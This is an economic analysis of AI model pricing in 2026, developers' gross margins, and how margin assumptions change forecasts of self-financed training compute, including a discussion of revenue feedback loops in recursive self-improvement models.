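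The cloud marketplaces are also becoming more alike. The Information reported in the spring of 2026 that Microsoft had lost its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud, and that OpenAI planned to offer an agent product through Amazon's. A company that already buys Claude from Amazon could then try OpenAI's product without finding a new supplier.

Some of the largest buyers have a pressing reason to look for cheaper models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool that runs on AI models, had a gross margin of −23% in the quarter to January 2026. Its margin later turned positive, while its annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $2.7 billion in about five months. Companies like Cursor resell tokens to their customers, so they are sensitive to price changes, and any that can't pass the cost on have to find cheaper models or close.

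### Price cuts in 2026

Developers had begun to compete openly on price by the summer. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cut or froze their prices within six weeks.

Published prices show that some developers cut prices when they release a new model, while others hold them steady. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on brain recordings, lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at $1.50 per million input tokens and $9.00 per million output tokens. *RealityBench* (2026) lists its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, at $0.75 and $3.75, less than half as much for a typical mix of input and output. OpenAI charged the same $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol as for GPT-5.5, and xAI kept Grok 4.6 at the price of Grok 4.5.

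Anthropic cut prices in September. Tom's Hardware quotes the prospectus as saying that Claude Opus 5.5 does a task for about 40% less than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 does typical work for about 25% less than Fable 5. Anthropic credits "a combination of a lower price and improved efficiency" and says it preserved its margins. Outsiders can't check this, because the company doesn't publish margins for individual models or say how much of the 40% came from each cause.

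The claim is plausible, and it wouldn't matter much if it were somewhat wrong. Suppose Opus had Anthropic's average margin of 85%, so that a task sold for 1 cost 0.15 to serve. If the price fell to 0.60 and the serving cost stayed the same, the margin would still be 75%. If each task used a quarter fewer tokens and the rest of the price cut came from a lower price per token, the margin would be about 81%. Keeping it at 85% would require the serving cost to fall by 40% too.

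With an elasticity of 1.5, the 40% price cut would more than double the number of tasks and raise revenue by 29%. Gross profit would also rise by 29% if the margin held, and by 14% if the serving cost per task hadn't fallen. But without any saving in compute, Anthropic would have needed more than twice as many chips for this work, and it had none to spare. An efficiency gain lets a developer with too few chips lower its price and still serve the extra demand.

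Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to about 50% in the third quarter, but the September cuts can have affected at most one month of that quarter. Their effect on revenue and margins will mostly appear in the fourth quarter's accounts.

### The price of open-weight models

Open-weight models sell for a small fraction of the price of the leading American models. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *EEGAgentBench* (2026) recorded the prices below in mid-2026, in dollars per million tokens. The last column is calculated for three input tokens to one output token, the mix that Zhu and Epoch AI use.

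| Model | Input | Output | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 5.00 | 30.00 | 11.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5.00 | 25.00 | 10.00 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 2.00 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 0.66 | 3.41 | 1.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.435 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro (Xiaomi) | 0.435 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro costs about a twentieth as much as Opus 4.6. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 in early 2025, so it has more than halved its price while offering a better model, and *RealityBench* notes that it charges half its usual price outside peak hours. Anthropic couldn't match DeepSeek's prices and still cover its serving costs, because it spends about 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue, and DeepSeek charges about 5 cents for what costs a dollar from Opus. This comparison is rough because it compares Anthropic's average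 margin across all sales with the list price of one model.

So far Anthropic hasn't had to match it. Stanford HAI found that the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that the market was divided by difficulty. Open-weight models offered much of the best value at low and medium cost, while closed models made up most of the group with the fewest errors.

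Some customers may still pay more for models that can complete long, difficult tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on long computer tasks and estimates the cost at list prices. Including the cost of failed attempts, each solved task cost $19 with Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 and $838 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the test. Customers have little reason to pay 44 times as much for a task that both models can do. Astra's price makes sense only for work that cheaper models can't finish, and a developer needs enough of that work to use its chips fully.

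Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are a smaller threat than they appear, because frontier developers also keep making each level of performance cheaper. GPT-5.6 Luna is evidence for this, since that 725-fold fall in price came from a closed developer. But his argument is stronger for a developer's market share than for its margin. If OpenAI keeps a customer by selling Luna at 0.04 cents a question, it keeps very little revenue unless the customer asks far more questions.

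Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* draws the opposite conclusion from the same report. It argues that customers who expect something better and cheaper within months have little reason to commit to one supplier, and that a developer with a brief lead will struggle to make large profits. The article describes how a lead shrinks but leaves out how much a developer can earn before the lead is gone. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when all its models faced cheaper competition.

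### What could hold margins up

New models are a developer's best protection against shrinking margins. Models less than six months old already bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, so it mainly sells the newest capability, where the premium is highest. But new models are expensive to train, and a rival with an equally good model would remove the premium at once, even if Anthropic's customers liked its existing model.

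Switching costs protect a developer for longer but probably cover fewer of its sales, since a company that uses a model through a cloud marketplace may only have to change the model's name in its settings. Anthropic may also have slowed its imitators in August, when, according to Grandhi, it cut off the customers who had broken its rules. OnlyCFO reports that most of them were companies using Claude's answers to improve their own models. Rivals can still train on other models' answers or do the research themselves.

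Scarce capacity has probably done more than either to keep margins near 85%, and it is the protection most likely to disappear. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and Anthropic has ordered far more capacity than it now uses. It will owe rent on those chips whether or not it uses them, so serving one more customer on an idle chip will add almost no cost, and almost any price will be better than none. Airlines have the same incentive to discount empty seats. Unlike an airline, though, an AI developer can give its idle chips to its researchers, so it will not accept a price below the value of that research.

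OpenAI's forecasts suggest that margins might settle between 52 and 67%. By the elasticity rule, that range corresponds to customers with an elasticity of 1.5 to 1.9, though the forecasts may also include the cost of free users. A 20% margin would require models as interchangeable as those in the two-developer example, and the wide price differences between comparable models suggest that they are not. For Anthropic, a fall from 85% to around 60% seems more likely than a collapse or no change, if it stays at or near the frontier. If its other costs stayed at their first-half level of 53% of revenue, a 60% margin would leave 7% of revenue for research compute instead of 32%.

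## How far the margin correction changes forecasts of training compute

A forecaster who assumes that all revenue pays for training overstates the self-financed budget by a factor of 1/s, where s is the share of revenue that does pay for training. If s is one third, the forecast budget is three times the actual one. Correcting this can delay the date at which training compute reaches a forecast level by only a few weeks, or it can mean that compute never reaches that level, depending on how fast revenue grows and whether training causes that growth.

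### If revenue grows regardless of training

Suppose that revenue grows by a factor g every year for reasons unrelated to the size of the company's training runs, and that s stays constant. After t years revenue is R₀gᵗ and the training budget is sR₀gᵗ, so the two grow at the same rate. The forecaster expects the budget to reach some amount X when revenue reaches X, but the company has to wait until revenue reaches X/s. The forecast is early by the time revenue takes to grow by a factor of 1/s:

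delay = ln(1/s) / ln(g) years.

With s at one third, the delay is a year if revenue triples annually and a little under six months if it grows tenfold.

| Self-financed share | Revenue grows 1.5-fold a year | 2-fold | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 months | 4 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| 50% | 21 months | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 33% | 33 months | 19 months | 12 months | 6 months |
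| 20% | 48 months | 28 months | 18 months | 8 months |

According to You and Bye, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a yearly pace of 7.5-fold by August 2026. At those rates, a one-third share of revenue would have delayed the training budget by about 12, 9 and 7 months respectively. They also write that growth would normally be expected to slow from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50%, then to 20 to 30%. At 25% a year, the delay is nearly five years. The margin therefore matters more to forecasters who expect slower revenue growth.

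The delay is shorter for a milestone in effective compute, which also grows when chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. If revenue also triples and a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. A one-third share then delays a milestone by five months instead of twelve.

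The delay is probably longer than five months, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Some algorithms also help only in very large training runs, so a company with a smaller budget benefits less from them. If training compute were the only limit on the gains from algorithms, the delay would be about nine months.

Investors can shorten or remove the delay. If they add funding equal to a constant proportion of revenue, the training share of revenue, T/R, replaces s in the formula. Anthropic's research compute was 103% of its revenue in the first half of 2025, so a forecaster who assumed all revenue went to training would have been almost exactly right, but only because investors were paying. A year later the share was 36%, which implies a delay of about five months if revenue keeps growing 14-fold a year, or eleven months if growth slows to threefold.

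### If training drives revenue

Now suppose that training itself raises revenue. Let K be a developer's stock of research compute, measured by what it cost, and let f(K) be the yearly revenue that a stock of that size makes possible. If the developer puts the self-financed share into more compute, the stock grows at the rate

K′ = s f(K).

The time needed to get from K₀ to K₁ is

(1/s) × ∫ dK / f(K), taken from K₀ to K₁.

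The integral doesn't contain s, so every milestone takes 1/s times as long as it would if all revenue went to training. If s is one half, a milestone forecast for two years from now arrives in four, and one forecast for ten years arrives in twenty, so the error grows with the length of the forecast. If K would triple each year with s at 1, it would reach 81 times its starting size in four years. With s at one half, K grows 1.73-fold a year and takes eight years to reach that size. If revenue instead tripled each year regardless of K, the same correction would delay the milestone by less than eight months.

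Halving s doubles the wait whatever the shape of f, including in both of the following cases. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* treats a model's output as a function of its training compute and proportional to the compute used to run it. Doubling both would then more than double output, since the model would be better as well as more widely used. If customers paid in proportion to output, revenue would grow faster than compute and the loop would speed up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that revenue from larger models is bounded or grows too slowly to justify the expense.

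The result depends on other assumptions, including constant compute prices. If a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, as Epoch AI estimates for recent years, halving s lengthens two years to 3.1 instead of 4, and four years to 5.5 instead of 8. Prices could also rise. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world has, and within a few years their growth may depend on how fast chipmakers can expand production. Past that point, spending more mostly raises the price of the same chips, so a forecaster who overstated the money by a factor of two would overstate the compute by less than that.

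The formula also leaves out outside finance. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a forum post, uses an example to show why a fast-growing developer needs it. With a gross margin of 50%, a developer can use half its compute to serve customers, and the revenue pays for the other half. But suppose it needs three times as much compute next year and wants to use as much compute for research this year as it will use to serve customers next year. Serving will take half of next year's compute, or 1.5 times all the compute it has now. Its current chips can't provide that much, so it has to use other companies' machines. In the post's account, it serves some customers through cloud providers at a worse margin and keeps more than half of its own chips for research.

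Finally, the formula assumes that the compute a developer buys lasts forever. If a quarter of the chips wore out each year, the stock in the example would grow 2.25-fold annually with all revenue going to training, but only 1.3-fold with half of it. Halving the share of revenue spent on training would then triple the time needed to reach a milestone, instead of doubling it.

Renting makes the loop even more sensitive to margins, because this year's payment buys only this year's compute. Suppose every dollar spent on training brings in three dollars of revenue the following year. If all revenue went to training, spending would triple each year. If half did, spending would grow 1.5-fold each year and milestones would take 2.7 times as long to reach. If one third did, spending wouldn't grow. Anthropic gets most of its compute through leases and cloud contracts, so the rental version describes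 it better than K′ = s f(K) does. When a developer rents its chips and funds training from its own revenue, a thin margin can stop growth, whereas in the simple formula it can only slow it.

### If the share itself changes

The self-financed budget is s times R, so its yearly growth factor is the growth factor of revenue times that of s. A developer whose share rises from 20% to 60% over two years gets an extra factor of three, or 1.73 a year. After that the extra growth has to stop, since s can't exceed the gross margin, and the gross margin can't exceed 100%. A developer that starts at 32%, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, could gain at most a factor of about three, even if serving, staff and resellers all became free. If revenue triples annually, one more year of revenue growth raises the budget by about the same factor.

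The share can rise without any change in the gross margin. In the table below, the invented company from earlier keeps its 60% margin while its revenue triples and its other costs double every year.

| Year | Revenue | Other costs | Self-financed share | Research budget | Growth in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 20% | 20 | |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 33% | 100 | 5.0-fold |
| 2 | 900 | 160 | 42% | 380 | 3.8-fold |
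| 3 | 2,700 | 320 | 48% | 1,300 | 3.4-fold |

A forecaster who extended the first year's fivefold growth would predict a budget of 2,500 in year 3, almost twice the true figure. One who assumed that all revenue went into training would also be wrong, but by less each year, with a forecast 18 months early at the start and 8 months early by year 3.

Price competition reverses the process. If rivals forced the company's margin down to 40% in year 3, its budget would be 760, only double the previous year's, even though revenue had tripled. For Anthropic, the fall to a 60% margin considered earlier would cut s to 7%. Revenue would then have to grow 4.6-fold to restore the old budget, which would take about 17 months if revenue tripled each year.

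A smaller reversal would also reduce the share of revenue available for training compute. If Anthropic's gross margin fell from 85% to 71% (the low end of the earlier estimates) in the third quarter of 2026, a share of 32% would fall to 18%.

A developer that can borrow freely would react less. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) models a monopolist that sells tokens and chooses how much data and compute to put into training so as to maximise its profit. A much simpler calculation gives the flavour. Suppose that 1% more training spending always raises revenue by b%, where b is below 1. The developer keeps spending until the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar of gross profit, which happens when

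T = b × m × R.

With b at one half and a margin of 60%, training takes 30% of revenue. The training share is also proportional to the gross margin here, even though the developer can spend outside money. When the margin falls from 85% to 60%, the training share falls by only 29%, while Anthropic's self-financed share would fall by nearly 80%. Thin margins therefore reduce training budgets mostly because investors refuse to cover the difference.

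### Models fitted to past spending

A forecaster who fits a model to what developers have actually spent on training avoids most of this problem, because the spending data already reflect serving costs, salaries, reseller fees and investor funding. In the first case, fitting T = κR to the data gives the training share, κ = s + F/R, so the forecaster doesn't need to know the margin. In the second, the forecaster observes K and its growth, and so estimates s f(K) as a single quantity. Multiplying that estimate by s again would count the margin twice.

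The reply works for the published models that start from chips or from past training costs. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and that trend already reflects the margins and outside investment of the period. A forecaster who extends it needs to ask only whether s or outside finance will change.

Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute of all kinds in the first half of 2025, twice its revenue. A forecaster who applied that ratio to the company's actual revenue for the first half of 2026 would have predicted about $33 billion of compute spending, but Anthropic spent $8.95 billion. Extrapolating the growth in compute spending would have been more accurate. That spending tripled in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), and another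 tripling from the first half of 2025 would have given $7.0 billion, about a fifth too low.

The reply is weaker for the AI Futures Project's revenue method, because that method's fit to past revenue holds only as long as its forecasters are right about serving margins.

### A test on Anthropic's accounts

If training spending were a constant share of revenue, both would grow by the same factor. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but its research compute grew about fivefold, by Tom's Hardware's estimate. The last column of the table below divides the logarithm of the growth factor for spending by the logarithm of the growth factor for revenue, so a constant share would give 1.

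| | Revenue growth | Spending growth | Ratio of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all compute, 2024 to 2025 | 12-fold | 3-fold | 0.44 |
| Anthropic, all compute, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 14-fold | 3.8-fold | 0.51 |
| Anthropic, research compute, same half-years | 14-fold | 4.9-fold | 0.60 |
| OpenAI, research and development, 2024 to 2025 | 3.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 0.71 |

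So a 1% rise in Anthropic's revenue went with a rise of about 0.6% in its research compute. If that relationship held, a developer that tripled its revenue would not quite double its research compute. The OpenAI row is a rougher comparison because it includes researchers' pay, but it shows a similar pattern.

The self-financed share s wasn't constant either. It rose from −81% to 32% over the same year, so the data count against a constant s as well as a constant training share.

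One year of data from one company is enough to show that neither is a reliable rule, but not where the training share is heading. The share will fall at any developer whose sales far exceed the forecast behind its chip orders, and the pattern might disappear in a year when sales match the forecast. Epoch AI's estimate of $4.1 billion of research compute in 2025 implies a share of about 90% that year, so most of the fall came in the first half of 2026, when revenue jumped.

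In the third quarter of 2026, compute spending grew faster than revenue, and the ratio rose to 1.5. A forecast that extended the earlier ratio of 0.6 would have missed this change.

### The loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*

Cunningham and colleagues model the same loop as part of a larger system to find when AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in any outside input, such as the number of human researchers. Each link in their system has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities, and progress accelerates by itself when the combined strength of the loops exceeds 1.

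In the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and that AI helps find better algorithms. In the economic loops, more capable AI raises output, which leads to more compute and data. Output can mean a whole country's output or a single AI company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the loop through company revenue is already operating.

They assume that spending on compute and data rises by 1% for every 1% rise in output. Any constant share s satisfies this, because 1% more revenue gives 1% more training money whether the share is 20% or 80%. A constant s therefore affects how long the loop takes, as in K′ = s f(K), but drops out of their condition for whether progress accelerates. The share affects acceleration only if it changes. If spending on compute and data rose by 0.6% for every 1% rise in revenue, as research compute did at Anthropic, the economic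 loops would be 0.6 times as strong.

Cunningham and colleagues quantify only the core loop, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the economic loops to be slower. They find that AI progress would keep accelerating on its own if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, and the company's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, or about 9% per point. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, though they expect the gain per point to be rising. In a note published by the evaluation group METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

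Nobody has estimated the strength of the economic loops, and the paper lists this as future work. Two published numbers allow a crude estimate for a single company. The economists' estimate of how capability responds to training compute implies that ten times the compute adds about 15 points to the index, and the AI Futures Project found that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. So ten times the training compute goes with ten times the revenue, and f(K) is roughly proportional to K. If the training share is constant, the loop's strength is about 1. With Anthropic's 0.6, it would be about 0.6.

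The core loop, at 9% against a threshold of 15%, also has a strength of about 0.6. The two strengths would add up to more than 1 under either assumption about the share. That sum deserves little weight, because revenue and capability rose together in years when AI was also spreading to new customers, so the revenue figure probably overstates how much better models increase sales. Money also moves slowly through the revenue loop, since a developer waits a year or more for the chips it orders.

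Cunningham and colleagues suggest treating output as a company's whole budget, because they think most AI development is funded by investors acting on their expectations rather than by current revenue. Researchers would then measure how much more money a developer can raise from customers and investors combined when its models improve. In that case, the gross margin would affect training mainly through the margins investors expect in the future.
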